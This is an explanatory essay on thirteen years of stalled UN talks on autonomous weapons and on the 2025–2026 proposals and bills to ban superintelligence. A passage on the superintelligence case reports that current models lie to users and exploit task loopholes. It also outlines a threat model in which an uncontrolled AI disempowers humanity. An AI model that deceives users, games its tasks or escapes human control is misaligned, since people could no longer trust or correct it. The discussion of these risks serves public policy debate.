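# The stalled campaign to ban autonomous weapons, and what it says about banning superintelligence

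## The two proposed bans

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners have asked for an international treaty against such weapons since 2013, and diplomats have discussed the idea in Geneva since 2014 but have not started negotiating a treaty. On 21 November 2026 the main forum for the talks again postponed the decision on whether to start, and gave its experts until 2028 to draft a text whose legal force is undecided.

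A second and much younger campaign wants states to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability across nearly all cognitive work. Its supporters also hope for a binding international agreement, and the talks on autonomous weapons are the closest recent attempt to reach one for a technology built on AI. People disagree about how similar the two cases are, and the answer depends largely on what each ban would forbid.

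### How an autonomous weapon attacks

The Harpy is an Israeli weapon that resembles a small pilotless aircraft. A crew programs it with an area to search and the kind of radar signal to search for, then launches it from a truck. It flies to the area and circles. When a radar on the ground switches on and the signal matches, the Harpy dives at the antenna and explodes. The crew chose the place, the hour and the type of target, but nobody chose that particular radar or looked to see what stood next to it. With an ordinary guided missile, a person picks the target first and the software only guides the missile to it.

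In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who has argued for a ban before the Geneva delegates, compares the machine's choice to that of a chess program. Programmers write the program but do not pick its moves, and within a few turns it reaches positions no one has seen before. The weapon needs no consciousness or malice to choose this way. It calculates from what its sensors pick up after launch, which the operator did not know when launching it.

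Russell's account excludes remotely piloted drones, because a human pilot decides when to fire. It also excludes antimissile systems, which act on their own but target missiles, not people. Diplomats call the remaining weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and states still disagree about exactly what the term covers.

Some of these weapons are small and aimed at people. The Turkish Kargu-2 is a multicopter the size of a dinner plate that flies at 90 miles per hour with three pounds of explosive. According to a 2021 UN report, Kargus "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Russell interprets this as an autonomous attack, but the word "remotely" makes that uncertain, and the phrase does not establish that anyone died in a strike that no human directed.

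### What critics object to

The campaign group Human Rights Watch first argued that autonomous weapons could make mistakes. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, forbids attacks on civilians and the use of weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A 2013 UN report warned that autonomous weapons might break that rule, and Human Rights Watch gave the example of a machine that fires on children because they are playing with toy guns.

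The American and British delegations argue the reverse, that software will spare civilians if it identifies targets faster and more accurately than a tired soldier. Russell replies in Issues in Science and Technology that this claim depends on an unstated assumption that armies will use autonomous weapons much as they now use piloted drones. If more parties use them, more often and in messier settings, civilian deaths could rise even as individual strikes become more accurate. Both sides are making predictions, and the answer could differ from one war to the next.

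Campaigners also worry about legal responsibility. A court can convict an officer who orders an attack on a village. If software picks the village, the programmer did not choose it and the officer may not have known it would be attacked, which campaigners call an "accountability gap". Defenders of the weapons see no new gap because whoever launches one can be held responsible for criminal intent or criminal negligence, as with any other weapon. Proving negligence depends largely on what that person could have foreseen. Someone who sends a Harpy over a known air-defence site can foresee quite a lot, but someone who sends a machine to hunt people through a city for several hours may be able to foresee very little, which makes negligence harder to prove.

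Another objection is that a machine should never decide to kill, however well it aims. The Martens Clause in humanitarian law offers a basis for this objection. In cases that no treaty covers, it places people under the protection of "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called machines that decide to kill "morally repugnant" in 2019. Even Roger Carr, then chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, called delegating kill decisions to machines "fundamentally wrong" in 2016, and in 2017 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life. Russell doubted that such objections would move the governments that matter, because those governments distrust the morality of all the others.

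So in 2015 Russell appealed to the delegates' self-interest instead. An armed quadcopter could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish, and three grams of explosive could kill at close range. A shipping container might hold a million of them. Since no machine needs its own supervisor, a handful of people could release them all at once, programmed to kill, say, every male in a city between the ages of 12 and 60. Russell calls the result a cheap, scalable weapon of mass destruction, though he acknowledges that the scenario is speculative. He adds that such an attack could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing a visible line like the first use of a nuclear weapon.

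These objections do not all support the same rule. If the problem is error, testing standards might solve it, and the case for a ban weakens as the software improves. If the problem is that a machine makes the decision at all, accuracy is irrelevant and only a full ban would solve it. The fear of swarms supports a narrower limit on small, cheap weapons for killing people, which would still allow autonomous submarines and tanks. Campaigners have made all these arguments together, so "a ban on killer robots" has probably meant different things to different delegations.

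### Protocols, binding instruments and preemptive bans

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention itself is mostly procedural, and its prohibitions and restrictions are in separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left after a war. To join, a state only has to accept two of the protocols.

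Article 8 of the convention sets out how to add a new protocol. Any party may propose one. If a majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, agrees, the UN secretary-general convenes a conference, which can adopt a text. In practice the parties do most of the work before the conference. They give a group of governmental experts a mandate, the group discusses and drafts, and the parties then decide what to do with the draft. By custom they decide by consensus, so one objection can block a finished protocol or even a mandate to negotiate one. After adoption, each state chooses whether to accept the protocol, which takes effect six months after the twentieth acceptance and binds only the states that accept it.

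Diplomats call a treaty or protocol of this kind a "legally binding instrument", and much of the dispute in Geneva is about whether the rules should be legally binding. A declaration or a set of guidelines can contain the same sentences as a treaty, but a government that ignores it breaks no law. In 2021, when around 30 countries had declared support for a treaty, the United States proposed a "non-binding code of conduct" instead. States that cannot get binding rules in the CCW could negotiate a stand-alone treaty elsewhere, either by majority vote or among only the states willing to join.

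A ban is preemptive if states agree on it before the thing banned is in general use. More often they ban a weapon afterwards, as they did with gas after the First World War. The standard example of a preemptive ban is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. In 2013, autonomous weapons were a candidate for one too. A ban on them would be less preemptive now, because by the time Russell wrote, soon after the 2021 talks, more than a dozen nations were developing highly capable versions and some forces were already using autonomous weapons in combat.

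A preemptive ban is attractive because nobody has to scrap an arsenal. The drawback is that governments must write a legally sound definition of something they have not yet seen.

### What a superintelligence ban would forbid

Superintelligence has not yet been built, but several leading AI companies say they intend to build it. People who want to prohibit it do so mainly because they expect loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

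*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives the reasoning. The behaviour of a modern AI system comes from an automated training process rather than line-by-line programming. The process adjusts billions or trillions of numerical settings, called weights, until the system performs well, and no one can tell from the weights what the system will pursue in a situation unlike its training. Models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts. A system far more capable than people, with goals that nobody chose, might disempower humanity either deliberately, to stop people from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

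Many researchers think this is less likely than Scher and colleagues do. In a 2023 survey of people who publish at the top AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more, assuming someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. These are opinions about something that has never happened. Scher and colleagues base their case on the stakes, arguing that no government would tolerate a 10% risk of extinction from any other source. They also argue against waiting until the danger is clearer. Nobody can reliably predict when in training a dangerous capability will appear, so a government that waits may find out only after the system exists. On this view, a ban on superintelligence is useless unless it is preemptive, which is a stronger claim than anyone needs to make about drones.

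The best-known call for a ban on superintelligence is a one-sentence statement published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had earlier paid for a film against autonomous weapons. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon among the first signatories. By July 2026 the web page for the *Statement on Superintelligence* showed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

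The superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition that could be lifted once there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. The case against machines that decide to kill includes no conditions for ending a ban. Because the statement requires both conditions, neither scientists nor the public could lift the prohibition alone. It doesn't specify who would judge whether the conditions are met, or what counts as "broad" or "strong". That is normal for a petition, and it probably helped Prince Harry and Steve Bannon to sign the same one, but a treaty would have to settle these questions.

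A month later, in November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of this danger, published a draft agreement showing what such a prohibition might look like. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit together on the Executive Council that governs it, and other powerful states could join the council later. To stop AI from advancing toward superintelligence, the parties would prohibit training runs that use more than a set amount of computation, and require approval and monitoring for runs in a band below that threshold. They would also restrict research on better training methods, because otherwise developers could get more capable systems out of the same amount of computation. People could go on using existing AI models, and the draft explicitly exempts specialised work such as self-driving cars.

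Inspectors would track the world's AI chips and check how their owners use them. The coalition would start with export controls and sanctions against states outside the agreement or members caught cheating, and could go on to disrupt the offending project by other means. Scher and colleagues expect a long halt, potentially lasting decades. Their conditions for ending it are more specific than the petition's. They call for a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a record of solved problems over several years, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to continue the work. They acknowledge drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI and the end of the American lead.

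Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a ban "does not mean a global regulator". He wants strong countries to prohibit superintelligence at home, make bilateral agreements with others, and deter everyone else through Western control of the chips that frontier training requires. AI for defence and ordinary commerce would continue. He also rejects the milder proposal to pace AI development, which several company heads endorsed in September 2026, because he thinks slower development would still lead to the same outcome.

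ControlAI drafted the first of two national bills with the support of the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the bill as a first step toward an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the text published beforehand, defines a superintelligence system as any AI system that can cause serious damage to national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention how intelligent the system is. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a law firm's report on the introduction, gives essentially the same definition.

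Under that draft, anyone who intentionally works to develop such a system, or recklessly disregards the risk of developing one, commits a crime. Neither good intentions nor compliance with the industry's own safety codes is a defence. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would normally order the model destroyed.

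The bill also covers what its drafters call precursors to superintelligence. The government would monitor suppliers of computing power. Developers would have to take precautions against improving their systems' ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology. Trying to get AI systems to carry out AI research with little human direction would be an offence in itself, with the same penalties as building superintelligence. So although superintelligence does not exist, the bill would probably cover work that AI companies are doing now. It would apply only to activity in the United Kingdom, but it would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition and to hold or co-host a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months.

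Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the American counterpart, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates it to 3 September, but Pinsent Masons still described it as forthcoming after Sobel's speech of 8 September. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the bill would count an AI system as superintelligence if it "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or if it could destroy or disempower humanity. This definition is wider than the British one, since a system could meet it through its capabilities alone, even if it always obeyed people.

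Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on the most advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and MeriTalk describes a "corporate death penalty" that would force an offending company to dissolve. The bill would also direct the United States to pursue international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad.

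### Where the proposals stood at the end of 2026

Neither bill has its government's support. On the day Sobel introduced his, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the ban, and the government replied that it was not the right approach, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Sobel's is a private member's bill, a kind that seldom becomes law without government support. Sobel has also written of a coalition of over 125 parliamentarians, but that larger group supports binding regulation of the most powerful AI, a looser request than a ban.

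Burnham's position has since shifted somewhat. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI capable of improving itself without human direction had come much closer, and that the world was at a tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four guardrails on which he wants international agreement: people can direct AI systems and step in when something goes wrong; developers are open about risks; independent experts can check them; and the public can trust that AI serves good ends. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and he hopes its members will sign a "Manchester Compact" based on these guardrails at that November's summit. None of the four is a ban, but he attaches to them the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, which would rule out the systems defined in Sobel's bill if a government applied it strictly.

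A ban is further off in Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) judged the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, even though employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Its sponsors presented it as a priority for Democrats if they win back both chambers. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, they will have to introduce it again. The day before the bill's launch, President Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence". He had just announced that his administration would replace the word "artificial" with "super" in government documents, so he may not have meant what Sanders means by the word. But he had made his broader position clear in September, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president,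 according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

This matters more than the fate of any one bill for the treaty that Scher and colleagues outline, because their coalition starts with the United States and China. They wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt and that the political will did not yet exist. They therefore suggested working toward the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

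### The question

Accounts of the stalled weapons ban give several causes. Powerful militaries wanted the weapons. States could not agree on what counted as an autonomous weapon, and the consensus rule let a few governments hold up the rest. Nobody had a convincing way to check the software inside another country's drone. The public never pushed very hard for a ban, and negotiations moved more slowly than the technology.

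Each of these causes might also obstruct a ban on superintelligence, but there is no reason to expect them to do so equally. Armies want autonomous weapons because such weapons serve their owners. Sobel, however, told Parliament that superintelligence would be no tool for anyone, more like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". A government that believed him would have little to gain from building it, while one that shared Trump's view would have even more to lose from a ban on it than from a ban on drones. The question for each cause is how it worked in the weapons talks and whether it would obstruct a ban on superintelligence less, about as much, or more.

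## Thirteen years of talks

### How the subject reached Geneva

On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, the report that began the campaign. They argued that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to comply with humanitarian law, and that governments should agree by treaty not to develop, produce or use them. Human Rights Watch believed no army yet had such a weapon, and the experts it relied on expected the first within 20 to 30 years.

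In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and other non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, wanted the preemptive ban that *Losing Humanity* had proposed. A month later Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, asked every state to suspend the testing, production and use of these weapons until governments had agreed on rules. But Heyns reported to the Human Rights Council, which does not write arms treaties.

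France chaired the 2013 annual meeting of the parties to the CCW and proposed the subject. The parties took it up on 15 November, almost exactly a year after *Losing Humanity* was published. They agreed only to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts in May 2014 to discuss "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The experts could not negotiate anything, and the chair would report in his own name. A government that did not intend to accept a ban lost nothing by agreeing to this, which is probably why none objected. But the choice of the CCW also put every later step under the consensus rule.

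### Principles instead of rules

The informal experts met again in April 2015 and April 2016. The parties review the convention every five years, and at the Fifth Review Conference in December 2016 they set up the group of governmental experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite the name, most participants are diplomats and military lawyers who speak for their governments. Unlike the informal meetings, the GGE adopts a report by consensus, so every state that took part has agreed to its conclusions. The UN cancelled the first session, planned for August 2017, because several states had not paid their dues, and the group first met that November.

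Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed in 2018 that the group start negotiating a binding instrument. The group did not get that mandate and instead produced eleven guiding principles, which the CCW parties endorsed in November 2019. The first is that international humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons. Another is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Under the principles, states should also review new weapons for legality and consider the risk that terrorists might acquire them. The principles include advice not to describe the machines as if they were people, and an assurance that nothing in them should hold back peaceful uses of the technology.

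Almost all of this was already law or common sense. None of the principles prohibits any weapon or specifies how much human control is required. Still, they were the first text on the subject that every party had accepted, and for several years they were the only such text with much substance.

### The failed conference of 2021

The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, was treaty supporters' best chance so far to obtain a mandate to negotiate. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) reports that the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel all opposed any legally binding restrictions. Their opposition was enough to prevent a mandate, and the parties agreed only on further discussion with no clear objective.

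The American representative called this decision "a dream mandate" for all countries because it ruled nothing out. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who spoke for the campaign, called it "a complete failure, a disaster really", and Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, called it "a car crash". Open-ended talks are a good result for a government that wants no treaty, because the weapons remain legal while the talks continue.

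Coyle put the number of countries in favour of a ban at "60-odd", about twice Stuart Russell's count of declared supporters for the same year. Kahn counts the African Union's 55 members as supporters as a bloc, which may explain part of the gap. Some supporters had reservations. China backed a binding agreement but defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that the ban would not have covered much of the equipment it was developing, and Pakistan maintained that it needed such weapons unless a ban covered every country.

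After 2021 the campaign worked harder outside the CCW. In 2022, 70 states delivered a joint statement to the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. In October 2023 António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), jointly appealed for new international law. According to Stop Killer Robots, Guterres asked states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument". The Associated Press has since described 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, a much easier target, but states missed both deadlines.

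### Four votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly has 193 members and adopts resolutions by vote, so no single state can block one. Its resolutions on weapons are not binding, and it cannot order the CCW parties to negotiate, but its votes put governments on the record. Each resolution goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all the members, and then to the full Assembly some weeks later. Each year therefore has two vote counts, which differ somewhat because some delegations miss one of the votes and a few change their minds.

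| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia (and Niger, in committee only) |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States (full Assembly) |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | – | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States (committee, 29 October) |

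The vote counts for the full Assembly come from its library records, UN General Assembly (2023), UN General Assembly (2024) and UN General Assembly (2025), all titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The committee's 2023 count comes from a UN summary reproduced in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), and its 2024 count comes from the summary by the United Nations. The 2025 committee count is from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and the 2026 count is from an AFP report in The Times of Israel, *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*.

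The number of votes in favour has barely changed, but the Assembly has asked for more each year. In 2023 it asked the secretary-general to collect the views of states, international bodies, scientists and industry and to report back, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. In 2024 it arranged informal talks in New York for the following year, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. In 2025 it called on the parties to the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". By October 2026 the committee was calling for negotiations outright.

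The opposition changed more than the support did. India voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024 and did neither in 2025. Israel moved from abstaining to voting against. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the fifteen states that abstained in 2024. Five of them, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine, neither abstained nor voted against in 2025. Russia and Belarus have voted no every time. China has abstained every time, which the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

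The most important change was in the American vote. The United States voted for the first resolution in December 2023, according to Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023). In 2024 it neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. It voted against in 2025 and again in 2026.

The UN's summary of the 2025 session, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, contains no American explanation of the vote, so the reason has to be inferred. Two things had changed since the previous vote. Donald Trump had returned to office in January 2025, and the Assembly was now pointing toward negotiations rather than asking for reports and consultations. The change of government looks like the larger cause, because on the same day the United States also voted against two milder resolutions, one that set up only informal exchanges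 in Geneva on military uses of AI and one on transparency and confidence-building in outer space. The new wording may well have contributed.

The United States had already opposed binding rules in 2021, under President Biden, but it was still willing to vote for resolutions that stopped short of a treaty. In 2025 it gave up that willingness, a change that matters more politically than legally. Until then, Russia had been the only major military power to vote no, apart from India in 2023. Now the United States voted no as well.

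### Three years on one draft

While the Assembly voted, the expert group was working on a text. In November 2023 the CCW parties gave it a new mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements are the parts of an agreement, such as a description of the weapons it covers and the limits on their use. They could end up in a treaty, a declaration or nothing at all, so states that wanted a treaty and states that didn't could work on the same draft without either side giving way.

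The Netherlands chaired the group and kept a rolling text, a draft that the chair revises after each round of comments. The parties had planned to do the work in 2024 and 2025, but it took until September 2026. Their 2025 annual meeting, first planned for three days, was cut to one and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates of the group's two sessions for 2026.

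Support for negotiating on the basis of the draft grew quickly in that last year. Automated Decision Research, a group that monitors what governments say about autonomous weapons, tracks the count in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft good enough to negotiate from, and by the end of the year there were 46. Another 26 joined at the March 2026 session, many of them through a statement by the African parties to the convention, and four more joined at the final session, making 76. Seventy of those are parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, and could have opened negotiations under majority voting.

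These totals are easy to confuse with others used in the debate. Automated Decision Research has recorded 130 states that support a legally binding instrument in general terms. The 163 votes in the First Committee are a looser measure still, since a government can vote for a resolution on negotiations without committing itself to the result. The figure of 76 is the narrowest because it includes only states willing to start from this text. It is also the best measure of how many governments had moved from approving of a treaty to asking for talks on one.

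States opposed to a treaty were among the most active participants in the drafting. Russia spoke more often than any other country in the formal discussions of March 2026, followed by Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil. Of the 26 most active countries, 13 supported a legally binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

### The text of September 2026

The group finished on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. All participating states adopted its report, and the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement the next day, as Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The text is not binding.

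The report includes the first description of a lethal autonomous weapons system that the states had agreed on, at least on paper, in thirteen years of talks. They describe it, roughly, as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by its operator. The states also affirmed that compliance with international law requires human judgement and control, and included restrictions on systems that cannot comply. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari called the report "a significant diplomatic breakthrough" but judged the description a mixed success, because it leaves open questions that are likely to return in any negotiation.

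The campaigners' concern was instead that the text had been weakened. The United States and Russia had obtained cuts, some of them in the last hours of the session, and Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters it was "a real shame" that three years of work had come out so diluted, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) had asked states to keep what was already in the draft and to add two rules that it lacked when the session opened. One would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The other would restrict the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would rule out a civilian bridge that an army happens to be using.

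Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the text was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Guterres and Spoljaric had gone further in a renewed appeal on 25 August, before the cuts, calling the group's work "an ideal basis". The campaign had decided to accept the weaker text and use it to press for a mandate. The decision on that mandate now rested with the Seventh Review Conference in November.

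### The November mandate

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that the parties start negotiating rules. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. The ICRC and the campaigners wanted the work done in one year. According to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), around 100 countries backed binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and on the last night negotiators spent hours on a few words. They finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

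One of the disputed words was "negotiate". The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept it, so the parties chose another. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives the substitute as "develop", while the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), has "elaborate". Governments that spend two years drafting an international text will do much the same work whatever the verb, but a state that agrees to elaborate an instrument has not conceded that the result will be a treaty. This was probably the reason for the change.

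Under the mandate, the expert group has until 2028 to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems. It may also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, the Turkish broadcaster Anews reported. Thöni expects the discussions to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. Under what diplomats call a two-tier approach, states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and set conditions for the rest.

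The parties postponed deciding whether the rules will be binding. They also did not settle which weapons would fall into which tier, or commit to accepting whatever the group recommends. Their timetable fell between the American and campaigners' proposals.

There has been some progress since the 2023 mandate, under which the group was to formulate elements without addressing their nature. The group is now to produce an instrument and can give an opinion on its nature. But supporters asked in 2021 for negotiations on a treaty, and the parties have still not agreed to them.

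### Achievement or missed opportunity

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, and Thöni, the conference's president, both called the outcome a "significant achievement". Both had reason to present it favourably, given their roles. Thöni said multilateral diplomacy could still produce results in a divided world. Nakamitsu granted that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. She acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but said the parties "at least" had a mandate to draw up an agreement within two years, and the possibility of a binding one was "still open". She also criticised the procedural disputes for leaving no room to review how states were carrying out the convention, which is the purpose of a review conference.

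The ICRC was more critical. It said it "regrets" that the conference "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", called the result a missed opportunity, and reminded the parties that 163 states had voted for negotiations in October. This was fairly blunt for the ICRC, which usually phrases its criticism of governments carefully.

Campaigners were blunter. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, who founded the legal advocacy group Lex International, described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Verity Coyle, by now at Human Rights Watch, complained that the parties had not set out the steps needed to adopt new rules while the technology advances. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute also published the superintelligence statement, said states had agreed that it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th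 year", a slight overcount. An unnamed diplomat from a country that supports new law was less critical, telling Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

Nakamitsu's case is strongest if the talks were otherwise likely to collapse. The expert group's mandate was about to expire, Russia had been contesting the procedure all week, and any single party could have blocked a new mandate. The campaigners compare the outcome with what they asked for, and by that measure they are right. The parties have disagreed since at least 2018 about whether the rules should be binding, and in November 2026 they again agreed to leave the question open. The September text is a real improvement in drafting, but the talks have not yet led any government to accept a legal limit on these weapons.

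The campaign for a ban has stalled, but the talks have not ended. The preemptive treaty that Human Rights Watch proposed in 2012 is no longer possible because some armies now use autonomous weapons. States could still agree on a narrower treaty, either through the CCW or through a separate process that some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare for.

The deadline Guterres set will expire by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. Nakamitsu urged states to begin work the Monday after the conference. After the two years, the group may recommend that its text become a binding protocol. The parties would have to decide on that recommendation by consensus, so Russia, the United States or Israel could block it alone.

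## What states would have to give up

Most of the governments that resisted binding rules in November 2026 already build autonomous weapons or expect to. AFP's report in The Times of Israel compared them to the nuclear powers, which are also reluctant to accept limits on weapons they have acquired. Many of the states asking for a treaty would give up much less. In the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* (2018), Major Kathleen McKendrick of the British Army wrote that some of the calls for a ban came from states with neither the intention nor the ability to build highly automated weapons. Those states may still be right, and they have good reason to fear being attacked with such weapons. But under the consensus rule, a treaty also needs the agreement of the states that would lose something by it.

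### What autonomy adds to a weapon

The most immediate benefit is that an autonomous weapon keeps working when the enemy jams its radio. A remotely piloted drone sends video to its pilot, who sends commands back. An enemy can break this link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, and a drone that loses the link shortly before impact will probably miss. Software that recognises a tank and steers toward it does not need the link for those last seconds. A person has still chosen the target, so this drone is not an autonomous weapon. But if the jamming starts before the pilot has found a target, the drone is useless unless its software can choose one. Some armies avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, but the cable limits its range.

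Autonomous weapons also react faster than people. A ship's crew may have less than a minute between detecting a low-flying missile and its impact, so for decades navies have had guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. Few people object to these guns, but the same reasoning extends to attacks on artillery, vehicles and eventually soldiers. If one army's drones fire as soon as they detect a target and the other's wait for a person to approve each shot, the army that waits will probably lose more of its equipment. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect military leaders to conclude that machines should replace human operators, and add that failing to adopt the better system may even look irresponsible.

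A remotely piloted drone also needs a trained pilot for its whole flight, who often has to work within range of enemy fire. If software does the flying and searching, one person can launch a dozen drones. Ukraine's defence industry wants to develop such autonomous swarms, according to The Times of Israel. They would be most valuable to a country short of soldiers, or one whose voters will not accept many casualties.

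Small drones are cheap enough to lose. The US Army announced in December 2025 that $1 billion would buy about 340,000 of them over two years, or roughly $2,900 each, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts the price of 1,429 Patriot interceptors for the Army at $6.1 billion, or $4.3 million each. One interceptor costs as much as about 1,450 small drones. Interceptors do a different job, shooting down missiles and aircraft, but an army that can afford to lose a thousand weapons to hit one target can fight differently from one that can't.

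Low cost and autonomy reinforce each other. An army can buy 340,000 drones more easily than it can train and protect the pilots to fly them, so without autonomy the number of pilots limits how many drones it can use at once. Stuart Russell described small autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction because autonomy removes this limit.

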